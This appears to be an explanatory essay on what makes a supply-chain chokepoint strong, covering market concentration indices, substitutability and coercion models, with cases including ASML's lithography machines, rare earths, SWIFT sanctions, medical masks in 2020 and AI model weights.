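# What makes a supply-chain chokepoint strong: concentration, substitutability, replication lead time and observability

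## What a supply-chain chokepoint is

Governments that want to control a technology often try to control one thing that its makers or users need. This works for some things and fails for others. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips. Each machine leaves a factory, crosses a border and ends up at a known address, so a few governments can control who gets one. The Dutch government, for example, can stop a sale by refusing a licence. The weights of an AI model, by contrast, are a file of numbers that holds what the model learned in training. Once a developer publishes that file, anyone can download it, store it and pass it on, and governments can do little to control it.

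A supply chain is the series of steps that leads from raw materials to a finished product. A firm is upstream of another when it supplies that firm with an input, and downstream when it buys from it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) traces the AI supply chain upstream from the model. A model needs computing power, which comes from chips. Chipmakers need specialised machines and materials, and all of this depends on electricity and refined minerals. ASML, which makes lithography machines for chipmakers, is well upstream in this chain but has suppliers of its own, 5,100 of them according to its *2025 Annual Report*. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML can raise its output only gradually and depends heavily on suppliers such as the German firms Zeiss (optics) and Trumpf (lasers) to do so.

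A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that users can hardly avoid and that a few firms or governments control. Water is not a chokepoint in chipmaking, even though every chipmaker needs it, because no handful of firms controls the world's supply. A fashion house's handbags are not one either, because people can live without them, even though the house has complete control over them. Whoever controls a chokepoint has power over everything downstream that requires it, because nobody else can supply it. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses that power to shut its rivals out. Governments can do something similar, usually without owning anything in the chain, because they have legal authority over the firms that do.

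### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how states use chokepoints. Economic networks consist of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. In many networks, a few hubs have far more ties than the rest, because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, services gain value as more people use them, and a central organisation is often cheaper to run than a web of separate links. Once a hub exists, users who leave on their own lose more than they gain, and a competitor has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Businesses build hubs because they are efficient, and states with authority over those hubs can then use them as leverage.

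Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. The chokepoint effect is a state's ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it. The panopticon effect is a state's ability to gather information from what passes through the hub. The name "panopticon" comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few people at the centre can observe everyone else.

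Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. An intergovernmental body against money laundering asked for its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could hardly resist, since it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorist finance. Governments later used SWIFT to deny access as well. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it went on serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union prohibited the service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran's foreign minister later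 treated reconnection as a priority in the nuclear negotiations, which shows that the cut-off hurt, but Iran was under other sanctions at the time, so it is unclear how much.

On this account, a state needs both authority over a hub and laws and agencies that can give orders to the firms that run it. The United States had both in finance. On the internet it had the companies and cables within reach and used them for surveillance on a vast scale, but it had few legal means of making its technology firms cut others off, and several administrations preferred an open network anyway. Where authority is split, governments have to act together. The controlling coalition is the smallest group that can deny an input to a target or set conditions on the target's access. The target is the state, firm or person whose access the coalition wants to deny or supervise. For SWIFT in 2012, the coalition seemed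 to be the United States and the European Union jointly, and Farrell and Newman doubted that Washington could have acted against concerted European opposition. Washington came close to doing so in 2018, when SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, even though the EU resisted new restrictions on Iran. Who belongs to a coalition can therefore depend on whose threats a firm fears most, as well as on where it has its headquarters.

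Farrell and Newman tested their theory on bank messaging and the internet, and mention supply chains for goods only as a likely further case. Goods differ in two ways. First, users stay with SWIFT because everyone else uses it, whereas chipmakers stay with ASML because no other company can build its most advanced machines. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, draws a similar distinction between services protected by network effects and products that take a great deal of capital to make. Second, selling goods reveals less information. A payment network sees every transaction, while a machine's maker knows who bought it but may not know what the buyer does with it. Governments can get some of the missing information through export licensing, which also lets them restrict supply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, says in *Chained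 to China* that Beijing can demand details of a foreign buyer's supply chain and end users before it grants an export licence, and can use the answers to map foreign industries and find its next points of leverage.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain, not a commodity, so a product can also have one on its way to market and none in its production. Farrell and Newman gave oil as an example of a market too diversified to offer a single point of control, and that can be true even though about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz. In 2026, as Fishman recounts, Iran closed the strait to most traffic by hitting a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers with Iranian oil kept sailing while others stayed away.

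The idea is much older than its current name. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how a large state can steer its trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* reports that Hirschman's book received one brief summary in a political science journal and then almost no citations. Hirschman studied trade between pairs of countries, in which a small partner can escape by finding another customer or supplier. Farrell and Newman add the hub, which leaves the target without an alternative.

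Hirschman's central point, that lopsided dependence gives power, holds in both settings. Fishman illustrates it with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and other products. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of just one of these metals, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion, or 2.2 per cent of its output. That estimate may be too high, but even a loss a hundred times smaller would exceed China's export earnings.

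### The tools of control

Authority over a chokepoint must take a legal form, and four are common. An export licence is government permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, which is illegal without it. Conditions of sale bind the buyer after the purchase, for example through a certificate that names the end user and rules out resale. Mandatory screening requires a supplier to check each order and customer before delivery. Inspection lets officials or independent auditors visit the user and compare what they find with what the user has declared.

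None of these does much if the government cannot make its own firms comply. China learned this in 2010, when it cut off rare earth exports to Japan after a collision between ships near disputed islands. It never announced a ban, and smuggling showed that it did not fully control its exports. According to the Commission, the authorities then reduced the number of rare earth producers from over 100 to six by 2016, and a 2020 law brought scattered export rules into one system. From 2023 Beijing required export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite, and from April 2025 for seven rare earths. It then used the rare earth licences as leverage in trade talks with the United States.

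The threat of a control can also work before a government imposes it. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Chokepoints*, used large language models to search big collections of text for signs of economic pressure by governments, and counted threats that brought compliance without any formal measure. They found that firms respond differently to threats than to policies already in force. Looking only at controls in force therefore misses part of how governments use a chokepoint.

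### Three aims

What a government needs from a chokepoint depends on its goal. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence by the bargaining advantage an actor gains from its place in a network. This definition fits a government that wants concessions, but it fits less well when a government only wants to deny something to another and isn't seeking a deal.

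Slowing a rival state is an aim of this second kind. Fishman describes the American controls on chips for China as a strategy of attrition, meant to contain China's technological capabilities rather than change its policies. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Such a control can succeed even if some chips get through, because a rival that obtains a tenth of the chips it wants will usually fall behind one that obtains them all. How many chips get through and how many years the target needs to make its own both matter.

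To change a government's behaviour, whether by deterring a step or by compelling it to reverse one, the coalition must impose a loss that comes quickly and falls much more heavily on the target than on the coalition. The coalition must also be able to lift the measure, since a government has little reason to give way if the pressure will continue whatever it does.

These two aims can call for opposite policies. Fishman gives the example of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. To deter an invasion, Washington should sell China more technology, let its dependence grow and hold the cut-off in reserve, but to weaken China's forces beforehand, it should cut off the technology now. On chips, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued for tighter limits, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued for getting China "addicted". Another reason to hold back is that other governments watch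 each use of a chokepoint and prepare. After the United States sanctioned Russia over Crimea in 2014, China launched its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. Fishman does not think it threatens the dollar, and regards it as insurance that China could expand in a crisis.

Keeping a dangerous input from a small group is a different problem from restricting a state. A state building an industry needs thousands of deliveries, but a few people seeking the DNA of a dangerous virus may need only one. A control that stops nine orders in ten can therefore still fail completely if the group keeps trying. Almost every supplier has to take part, including the small ones, and somebody has to check individual orders, because the buyers will not announce their purpose. The task is easier in other respects, because a technique that a state could copy in a few years may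 stay beyond a small group for much longer, and governments that are otherwise rivals may cooperate, since few of them want such material in private hands.

### Four criteria and five cases

A chokepoint's strength depends on four properties, which largely overlap with published checklists such as Fishman's and the Commission's. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms or jurisdictions control supply, which economists measure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Substitutability is how well the target can replace the controlled supply with another supplier, product or method that already exists. Replication lead time is how long the target needs to build an adequate source of its own. Observability is how well outsiders can see who holds or uses the input, measure it, and check what they are told.

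The cases come from computing and biology. EUV lithography machines, ASML's most advanced, print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Advanced AI chips are the data-centre processors that developers use to train and run their models. DNA synthesis providers make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Laboratory reagents are the chemicals and enzymes that biologists use up in their daily work. Some are used in benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Some model weights are guarded files on a developer's servers, and others are open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download.

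## Concentration of suppliers and of governments

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of each seller's market share in per cent. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which has an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight, so one firm with 30 per cent of the market adds 900 points, while ten firms with 3 per cent each add 90 in total.

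Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to grasp than the index itself. The economist M. A. Adelman supplied this interpretation in 1969. The market above has the equivalent of about 3.8 equal-sized firms, slightly fewer than the actual four because their shares are unequal. Hirschman introduced the sum of squares in 1945, before Herfindahl.

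US agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and highly concentrated above that. In the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, five equal firms give 2,000 points and six give 1,667, so the threshold for high concentration falls between five and six equal firms. The agencies adopted the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and went back to 1,800 in 2023. The second Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. The threshold is a rule for judging mergers and has no special meaning for chokepoints. Five equal firms in five countries make a highly concentrated market, yet a government trying to cut off a target might need the help of all five countries.

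### Firms, countries and coalitions

Because governments act through the firms under their authority, they care more about countries' shares than firms' shares, and the two can differ greatly. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 490 for the organisations that developed frontier AI models in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares. The index by developers' nationality is about 5,539 for 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, but it covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give a country index of about 4,000.

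To work out how many others it must persuade, a government needs to know the coalition's combined share, which is the total market share of the suppliers over which at least one member has legal authority, counting each supplier once. A country index does not show this. Suppose a coalition wants to control 90 per cent of supply, since a target may get by on what the remaining sellers can spare. In one invented market, five countries have 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10 per cent. In another, one country has 40 per cent and six others have 10 per cent each. Both score 2,200 on the country index, but controlling 90 per cent takes four governments in the first market and six in the second. If 40 per cent were enough, the first would take two governments and the second only one.

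It also matters which countries the sellers are in. In the first market the coalition can do without the smallest country and still reach 90 per cent. If one of the countries with 20 per cent refuses, the others cannot get above 80, so they have to bring it in, even if it is a rival, or accept a weaker control. China accounted for 48 per cent of frontier model releases in 2025 and the United States for 41 per cent, so neither government could have kept such models from a third party without the other. It is also unclear whether anyone can withhold a model whose weights are public. DNA synthesis raises the same difficulty, because companies in both countries sell it. If the control is aimed at one of the two countries, the other cannot form a coalition with it.

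Two steps with the same score can also give power to opposing sides. Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of it. Rare-earth processing has the same score because China does about 90 per cent of it. Nearly all the supply of each step is under a single government, but advanced packaging could be withheld from China, while China could withhold processed rare earths from other countries.

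Chip-making equipment as a whole is less concentrated. Isaacs (2025) testified to the US Senate Finance Committee that US-headquartered companies hold almost half of the world market. If Washington acted alone, more than half of the market would stay open to the target, although the American share may be much higher for particular machines. Washington therefore needs partners with equipment makers of their own, such as the Netherlands.

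### Measurements along the AI supply chain

Akimitsu's paper, a single-author preprint of August 2026, puts the main steps of the AI supply chain on this scale. Most of the shares come from outside trackers: the routing platform OpenRouter for the use of models, Synergy Research Group for cloud computing, Counterpoint Research for high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip) and TrendForce for packaging. The figures for mining and for gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in small amounts, come from the US Geological Survey, and most of the refining figures come from industry bodies.

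| Step | Largest share | HHI | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | firm |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest together) | 1,410 | firm |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three largest together) | 2,030 | firm |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | firm |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | firm |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | firm |
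| Copper mining | 23% (Chile) | 1,206 | country |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | country |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | country |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | country |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | country |

Akimitsu grades every figure by how directly it was observed. Gallium counts as measured because its figure comes from official statistics, while cloud revenue is a proxy for installed computing capacity. Where a source lumps small sellers together, Akimitsu keeps them in the market total but does not square their share, so the result is a lower bound. This hardly matters for packaging, where the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 if a single firm did the other 10 per cent. It matters more for low scores, because a lower bound is enough to establish that gallium is above 1,800 but not that model use and cloud computing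 are below it, although they probably are.

The index figures are consistent with the market shares. The listed shares for gallium, 99.0 per cent for China, 0.7 for Russia and 0.3 for Japan, give 9,802, and rounding explains the gap of two points. For memory, a leading share of 57 per cent and an index of 4,174 imply that the other two firms have about 22 and 21 per cent, which is plausible for a market of three. The 1,800 mark matches the Department of Justice's definition, but Akimitsu describes it as the level at which agencies presume a merger to be anticompetitive and omits that the merger must also raise the index by more than 100 points. Akimitsu's 92 per cent for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips fits the "more than 90 percent" that Grebe (2026) gave in testimony to the US House of Representatives, though both figures may come from the same industry estimate. The shares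 for cloud, memory and packaging are unaudited estimates by market-research firms.

Akimitsu concludes from these figures that concentration rises from the models downstream to the minerals upstream. Part of that rise comes from a change of unit, since the upper rows of the table count firms and the lower rows count countries. Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American ones 33 per cent, so the use of models has an index of about 5,400 by country, compared with 1,150 by firm. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American, so cloud computing scores at least 3,969 by country. The rise is also uneven. Copper mining, far upstream, scores about as low as the use of models does by firm, and lithography, in the middle of the chain, has the highest score of all. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that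 a few steps have a single dominant firm or country and most of these are upstream of the models.

Within a single mineral, concentration rises more regularly along the chain. For graphite the index is 1,833 for reserves in the ground, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing, and copper, cobalt and rare earths follow the same order. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. Different governments can therefore have power over different steps of the same chain. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, so it could withhold ore from Chinese refiners, while China could withhold refined cobalt from other countries.

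### Where the market ends

A high index does not prove that a seller has power over its buyers. A firm may have a large share because its products are cheap and good, and if others can easily enter the market, it may lose that share as soon as it raises prices. A large buyer may also bargain hard. The antitrust economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu cites, therefore warns against treating concentration as a reliable measure of market power. US agencies allow for this by letting merging firms rebut the presumption against them.

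The index also depends on how broadly one defines the market. If ten products have equal sales and each has its own monopolist, each product scores 10,000 but the sector as a whole scores only 1,000. If four firms then take over the sector and each sells a quarter of every product, the score for each product falls to 2,500 while the score for the sector rises to 2,500.

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, found that the median index in narrowly defined consumer markets fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019, as Akimitsu reports. The abstract of an earlier version, in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), adds that concentration rose when the economists grouped the markets into broader sectors. Their explanation is that supplying neighbouring markets became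 cheaper, so efficient firms entered each other's markets.

Akimitsu replies that this dispute does not affect the supply-chain figures, because each step is narrow and users cannot substitute around it. The reply is convincing for graphite. Manufacturers can use synthetic instead of natural graphite, but China also makes 91 to 94 per cent of the battery-grade synthetic material, so a market that includes both is just as concentrated. The reply fails for cobalt, because more than 55 per cent of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2025 used a chemistry that contains no cobalt, up from about 10 per cent in 2020. The index of 6,241 for cobalt refining therefore overstates China's power over battery makers.

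Packaging is harder to judge because Akimitsu's figure covers only CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own process. A market defined by one company's process will nearly always look like a near-monopoly. If chip designers could adapt their products to other firms' methods within a reasonable time, the market should be defined more broadly, and TSMC's share would be smaller. Akimitsu asserts that designers have few or no ready substitutes but does not measure this.

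Market boundaries borrowed from antitrust are often too narrow for assessing a chokepoint. Agencies often ask whether a single seller of everything inside a boundary could profit from a small but lasting price rise, typically 5 per cent, and they widen the boundary if too many buyers would switch to something outside it. A chokepoint depends on what buyers do when supply stops, and a buyer who would never switch over 5 per cent may well accept a worse product at twice the price when the alternative is nothing. The price test also misleads for cheap inputs. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers would put up with a large price rise even if they had a substitute.

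A boundary can also be too wide to reveal a chokepoint. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models the end of trade between each of the 3,160 pairs among eighty economies. In the median pair, one side loses more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. The trade balance explains almost none of this difference, which depends on how much of each country's production relies on trade it cannot replace. In the model, the United States is stronger than each of its 79 partners, including China. But the model divides each economy into only fifty industries, so it cannot isolate an input as small as gallium. Its results can therefore describe a general rupture between two countries but miss a single input that one of them could withhold.

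### Hidden concentration

Even a correct index for one step can mislead, because competing sellers may all depend on the same supplier further upstream. Suppose ten equal firms in ten countries sell a product. The index is 1,000, and a coalition would need nine governments to control 90 per cent of supply. If all ten firms buy an essential part from one company, the government with authority over that company can control the supply alone. If six buy the part from one company and four from another, the index for the part is 5,200, and two governments are enough.

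AI models come close to this. About a dozen providers share the market on OpenRouter, but Nvidia alone supplies about 86 per cent of AI chips, TSMC packages most of those, and the most advanced chips need ASML's machines. Competition among model developers does not reduce this dependence. Buyers can also depend on materials that few of them think about. Grebe told the House that armed conflicts had disrupted supplies of neon and helium, which chipmakers need for lithography, and warned that a chemical supplier's exit can remove an input faster than others can expand production. Akimitsu cites research on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, whose effects spread to the suppliers and customers of the firms it hit and became large enough to affect the whole economy.

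Hidden dependence can also weaken a government that seems strong. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced logic chips, but its factories could not replace their lithography machines without the Dutch company ASML, so Taiwan's power over chip buyers depends partly on Dutch consent.

To find such links, researchers need to know who supplies whom, and market shares do not show this. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to collect this information in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 developers of large models, searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news articles, press releases and company blogs, and had a language model extract every relationship they mentioned. From more than 13,000 documents, they built a network of about 9,700 organisations. A chokepoint would appear in this network as an organisation that many others depend on, directly or through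 intermediaries.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals and that their map is densest around the large model developers with which the search began. The map is therefore likely to be thinnest far upstream, among the refiners and component makers where a hidden monopoly would matter most. Companies also publicise partnerships more readily than they admit to relying on a single supplier. Governments, unlike researchers, can compel companies to answer questions, for example through export licensing.

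## Substitutability and the loss from being cut off

Market shares show how much of today's supply a coalition could stop. The target's loss would depend on substitutability, which is how easily it could switch to other existing suppliers, products or methods.

The simplest substitute is the same product from another seller. A target may also switch to a different product. Aluminium can replace copper in overhead power lines, although Akimitsu puts its conductivity at only about 60 per cent of copper's. Sometimes a larger quantity of an inferior input can replace a better one. A developer that cannot buy the most advanced chips can link many simple ones together, but it pays for the extra hardware and electricity. A manufacturer can also redesign its product so that it no longer needs the restricted input. When the car industry ran short of chips, Tesla rewrote much of its cars' software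 within weeks so that they could use chips that were easier to get, as Dallas recounts in *Rethinking Export Controls*.

Many substitutes are too poor to replace the original material. A ferrite magnet contains no rare earths, but it has only about a tenth of the magnetic strength of a neodymium magnet, so it cannot take its place in a compact motor. Tungsten's substitutes reduce the amount of tungsten a product needs, but the product still needs some. Scrap helps much more with some materials than with others. Recovered cobalt covers a quarter of American consumption, while recyclers collect less than 5 per cent of rare-earth magnets at the end of their lives.

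Akimitsu argues that manufacturers faced with a high price usually use less of a material but seldom give it up. They have cut their use of rare earths per unit by nearly 30 per cent since 2010. Analysts long expected them to switch from copper to aluminium once copper cost three times as much. It has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years, and they have not switched. These examples only concern high prices, though, and a manufacturer that keeps buying expensive copper might still switch to aluminium if it could get no copper at all.

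### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure substitutability by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how much buyers change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If σ is 5 and one seller's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, buyers cut their purchases from that seller by about 5 per cent relative to the other. A high σ means the products are nearly interchangeable. At σ = 0, buyers need them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

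The same number gives the loss from a cut-off, if one assumes that σ stays constant whatever the prices and quantities. Suppose a buyer spreads its spending on an input over several suppliers, and let P be the lowest cost of a bundle of their products that does a given amount of work. In the standard model,

P^(1−σ) = b₁p₁^(1−σ) + b₂p₂^(1−σ) + …

with one term for each supplier, where p is the supplier's price and b reflects how well its product suits the buyer. A supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its term divided by the whole sum. If a coalition withdraws suppliers whose shares add up to ω (omega), a fraction ω of the sum disappears and 1 − ω of it remains:

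P_new^(1−σ) = (1 − ω) × P_old^(1−σ)

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−σ) gives the standard result:

P_new / P_old = (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ−1))

The buyer must spend this many times as much to get the same work out of the remaining suppliers' products. The formula applies when σ is above 1 and assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell any amount at their old prices.

| Share of spending cut off (ω) | Cost multiple if σ = 5 | Cost multiple if σ = 2 |
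|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 100 |

Control of the last few per cent of supply matters most. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 5, raising a coalition's share of supply from 85 to 95 per cent adds more to the target's costs than raising it from 50 to 85. Substitutability matters as much as share. A coalition needs half the market to double the target's costs when σ is 2, and almost 94 per cent when σ is 5. As σ falls towards 1, the cost increase from losing a given share of supply grows without limit. At 1 or below, the loss of a single supplier stops production, however small its share.

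A small share of an easily replaced market gives little power. Fishman illustrates this with tariffs, which restrict access to buyers instead of suppliers. The United States takes about 13 per cent of the world's imports, so an exporter that loses the American market can still sell to the countries that take the other 87 per cent. American tariffs sharply reduced Brazilian and Chinese sales to the United States in 2025, yet both countries' total exports reached record highs.

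### Power over whole economies

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, build the cost formula into a model of coercion. A dominant state, or hegemon, threatens to withhold inputs from foreign firms unless they do something costly, such as paying it money or ending their trade with a third country. A firm gives in if complying costs it less than losing the inputs would. The hegemon can therefore demand at most the firm's loss from being cut off, which the paper uses to measure power. Power is the logarithm of firms' profits with the inputs minus the logarithm of their profits without them, after the firms have rearranged their purchases as well as they can.

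For their main estimates the economists divide all inputs into two sectors, finance and everything else, and add up one term for each:

Power = β/(1−β) × Σ Ω × 1/(1−η) × log[1 − R + R(1−ω)^((η−1)/(σ−1))]

Here Ω is the sector's share of the target's spending on inputs, R is the part of that spending that goes abroad, and ω is the share of the foreign part that the hegemon controls. The elasticity of substitution is σ among foreign suppliers and η between foreign and home-made inputs. Returns to scale, β, are set at 0.8, so profits fall by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in input costs. The cost formula applies only to the basket of foreign inputs. A target suffers less if it buys little abroad, has good products of its own or spends little on the sector.

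The measure, applied to trade and production data for 2019, shows that much of the United States' power comes from finance, while nearly all of China's comes from goods. Most countries spend little on financial services, but the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services those countries import, and substitutes are poor. The economists set σ at 6 for goods and at 1.78 for finance, the latter being a weighted average of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. They also assume that η is half of σ, because home products replace foreign ones less well than foreign products replace each other.

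Clayton and colleagues stress how much power a hegemon loses if its share of an input falls from 95 to 85 per cent, but the loss is large only for inputs that are hard to replace. With their elasticities, being cut off from the hegemon raises the cost of the foreign basket for finance 47-fold at a 95 per cent share and 11-fold at 85 per cent, but for goods only 1.8-fold and 1.5-fold.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that an alternative provider with even 10 per cent of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a dominant power's coercion. The full measure supports a milder version of this. Suppose a country spends 5 per cent of its input budget on finance and buys a tenth of that abroad. If the coalition controls 99 per cent of the foreign part, a cut-off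 costs the country's firms about 15 per cent of their profits. At 90 per cent the loss is about 7 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is between 4 and 5. A rival provider that grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market therefore halves the loss, and further growth reduces it by much less. But 7 per cent of profits is a substantial loss, and a government might concede something to avoid it.

The claim also depends on the rival provider's capacity. The model holds prices constant, which means the remaining sellers can serve the target in full without charging more. That is plausible for payment services, where an extra customer costs little, and for a small country buying a widely traded good. It is much less plausible when the remaining sellers' factories are already full or the target is a large part of the market. If a country uses 30 per cent of the world's supply of some component and friendly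 sellers make 10 per cent, it cannot replace its imports even if those sellers supply no one else.

Clayton and colleagues give the real example of Russia, which developed its own payment system after the 2014 sanctions and connected to Chinese ones. They say this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. That fits the model, but Russia also kept exporting oil and gas, so it is hard to tell how much the payment systems contributed.

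The model describes the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, so it is of little use for studying the first weeks of a cut-off. It assumes constant elasticities and leaves out the time a target needs to build new capacity. It also leaves out indirect dependence, such as the Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam sells to the United States. Like Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model, it uses sectors so broad that they can hide one country's control of a single mineral.

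Trade data also record only what buyers chose in the past. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) warns that current trade shares can make habit and preference look like real constraints. A buyer may get 90 per cent of a material from one country because no other source is available, or because it has never looked for one. The study used network analysis and machine learning to look for exporters that would be hard to replace, and picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. By its own account, it gave China too little weight, so the method needs more validation.

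### Price and loss of supply

An input can be cheap and still be essential. Akimitsu starts from a basic result of production theory. If an input makes up a share θ (theta) of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Suppose an input accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, and a cut-off makes it twenty times as expensive, as in the table for σ = 2 and a loss of 95 per cent. The chip then costs at most 1.9 per cent more, so the manufacturer will pay. But if it cannot get the input at all, it cannot make the chip. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from minerals such as gallium lies in losing the supply. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024 and the price outside China rose sharply, but the higher price alone would hardly have affected chipmakers.

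A rise in the price of electricity does reach the user, because electricity is the largest single operating cost of running an AI model. The hardware still costs more than the electricity over its lifetime.

The cost formula handles cheap but essential inputs badly, because a σ above 1 implies that a buyer with enough money can always substitute other things. That is probably false for some materials. Akimitsu reports a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43 per cent. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8, at which the formula gives no finite cost for losing the material. Magnet makers could use much less of it and still be unable to do without it entirely.

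A control is also harder to enforce when the input is a small share of buyers' costs. Buyers will pay smugglers or sellers outside the coalition a very large premium, so higher prices will not deter them and the coalition has to stop nearly all deliveries. Buyers can also stockpile cheaply. The world produced about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which would take up about 150 cubic metres.

### Medical masks in 2020

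Medical masks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic show how much the loss from being cut off depends on time. According to Fishman, in January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American producers supplied less than 10 per cent of demand. When China curbed exports to keep masks for its own population, American shelves emptied. Health authorities discouraged the public from wearing masks so that doctors and nurses would have enough. By the summer, masks were plentiful enough for states and cities to require them, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, which filter out fine particles.

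Fishman concludes that masks were never a chokepoint because they were easy to substitute. Under the definitions used here, the recovery came more from new production than from substitution. Masks are simple and need little capital to make, so their replication lead time is short, and American factories were able to make many more of them. The substitutes that already existed in January 2020, other foreign sellers and the small domestic industry, could not fill the gap.

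The cost formula is misleading for the first months. If a buyer loses a supplier with 75 per cent of its purchases, the cost of the input rises 1.4-fold when σ is 5 and fourfold when σ is 2. Buyers could have borne either increase for something as cheap as a mask, but many people could not buy masks at all, because the remaining suppliers could not expand at once and every other country wanted masks too. The surge in demand contributed as much to the shortage as the Chinese restrictions did, so the case does not show the effect of a cut-off alone.

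Whether masks were a chokepoint therefore depends on what an exporting government wanted to achieve. It could have caused a shortage during the first wave of infections, but it would have lost its leverage over American policy within a year.

### Foreign availability

American export law has its own version of substitutability, called foreign availability. A control does little good if the target can buy the same thing elsewhere. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping them from end users. Under Commerce Department regulations, an item has foreign availability if a non-American source can supply a product of comparable quality, the product is available to the target country, and the quantities are large enough to make the American control ineffective. The quantity condition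 accounts for limits on how much other suppliers can produce, which the cost formula leaves out.

The test also shows how a government can strengthen a control. If allies impose the same restriction, their products no longer count as an alternative, and the 2018 act accordingly describes multilateral controls as the most effective. Washington can also extend its rules to some foreign-made products that rely on American technology. Either step raises ω in the formula. Sanctions researchers call a country that helps the target a black knight, and the worry is that one with enough capacity will step in.

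Dallas, a professor at Union College, accepts the principle but thinks officials apply it too narrowly. They usually judge a chokepoint's strength by the American share of a product's market. This works if the chain is linear and the target needs its final product to reach its goal. If the target can reach its goal by more than one route, a coalition can control nearly all the supply on one route and still achieve little. Dallas calls this a "mirage" chokepoint.

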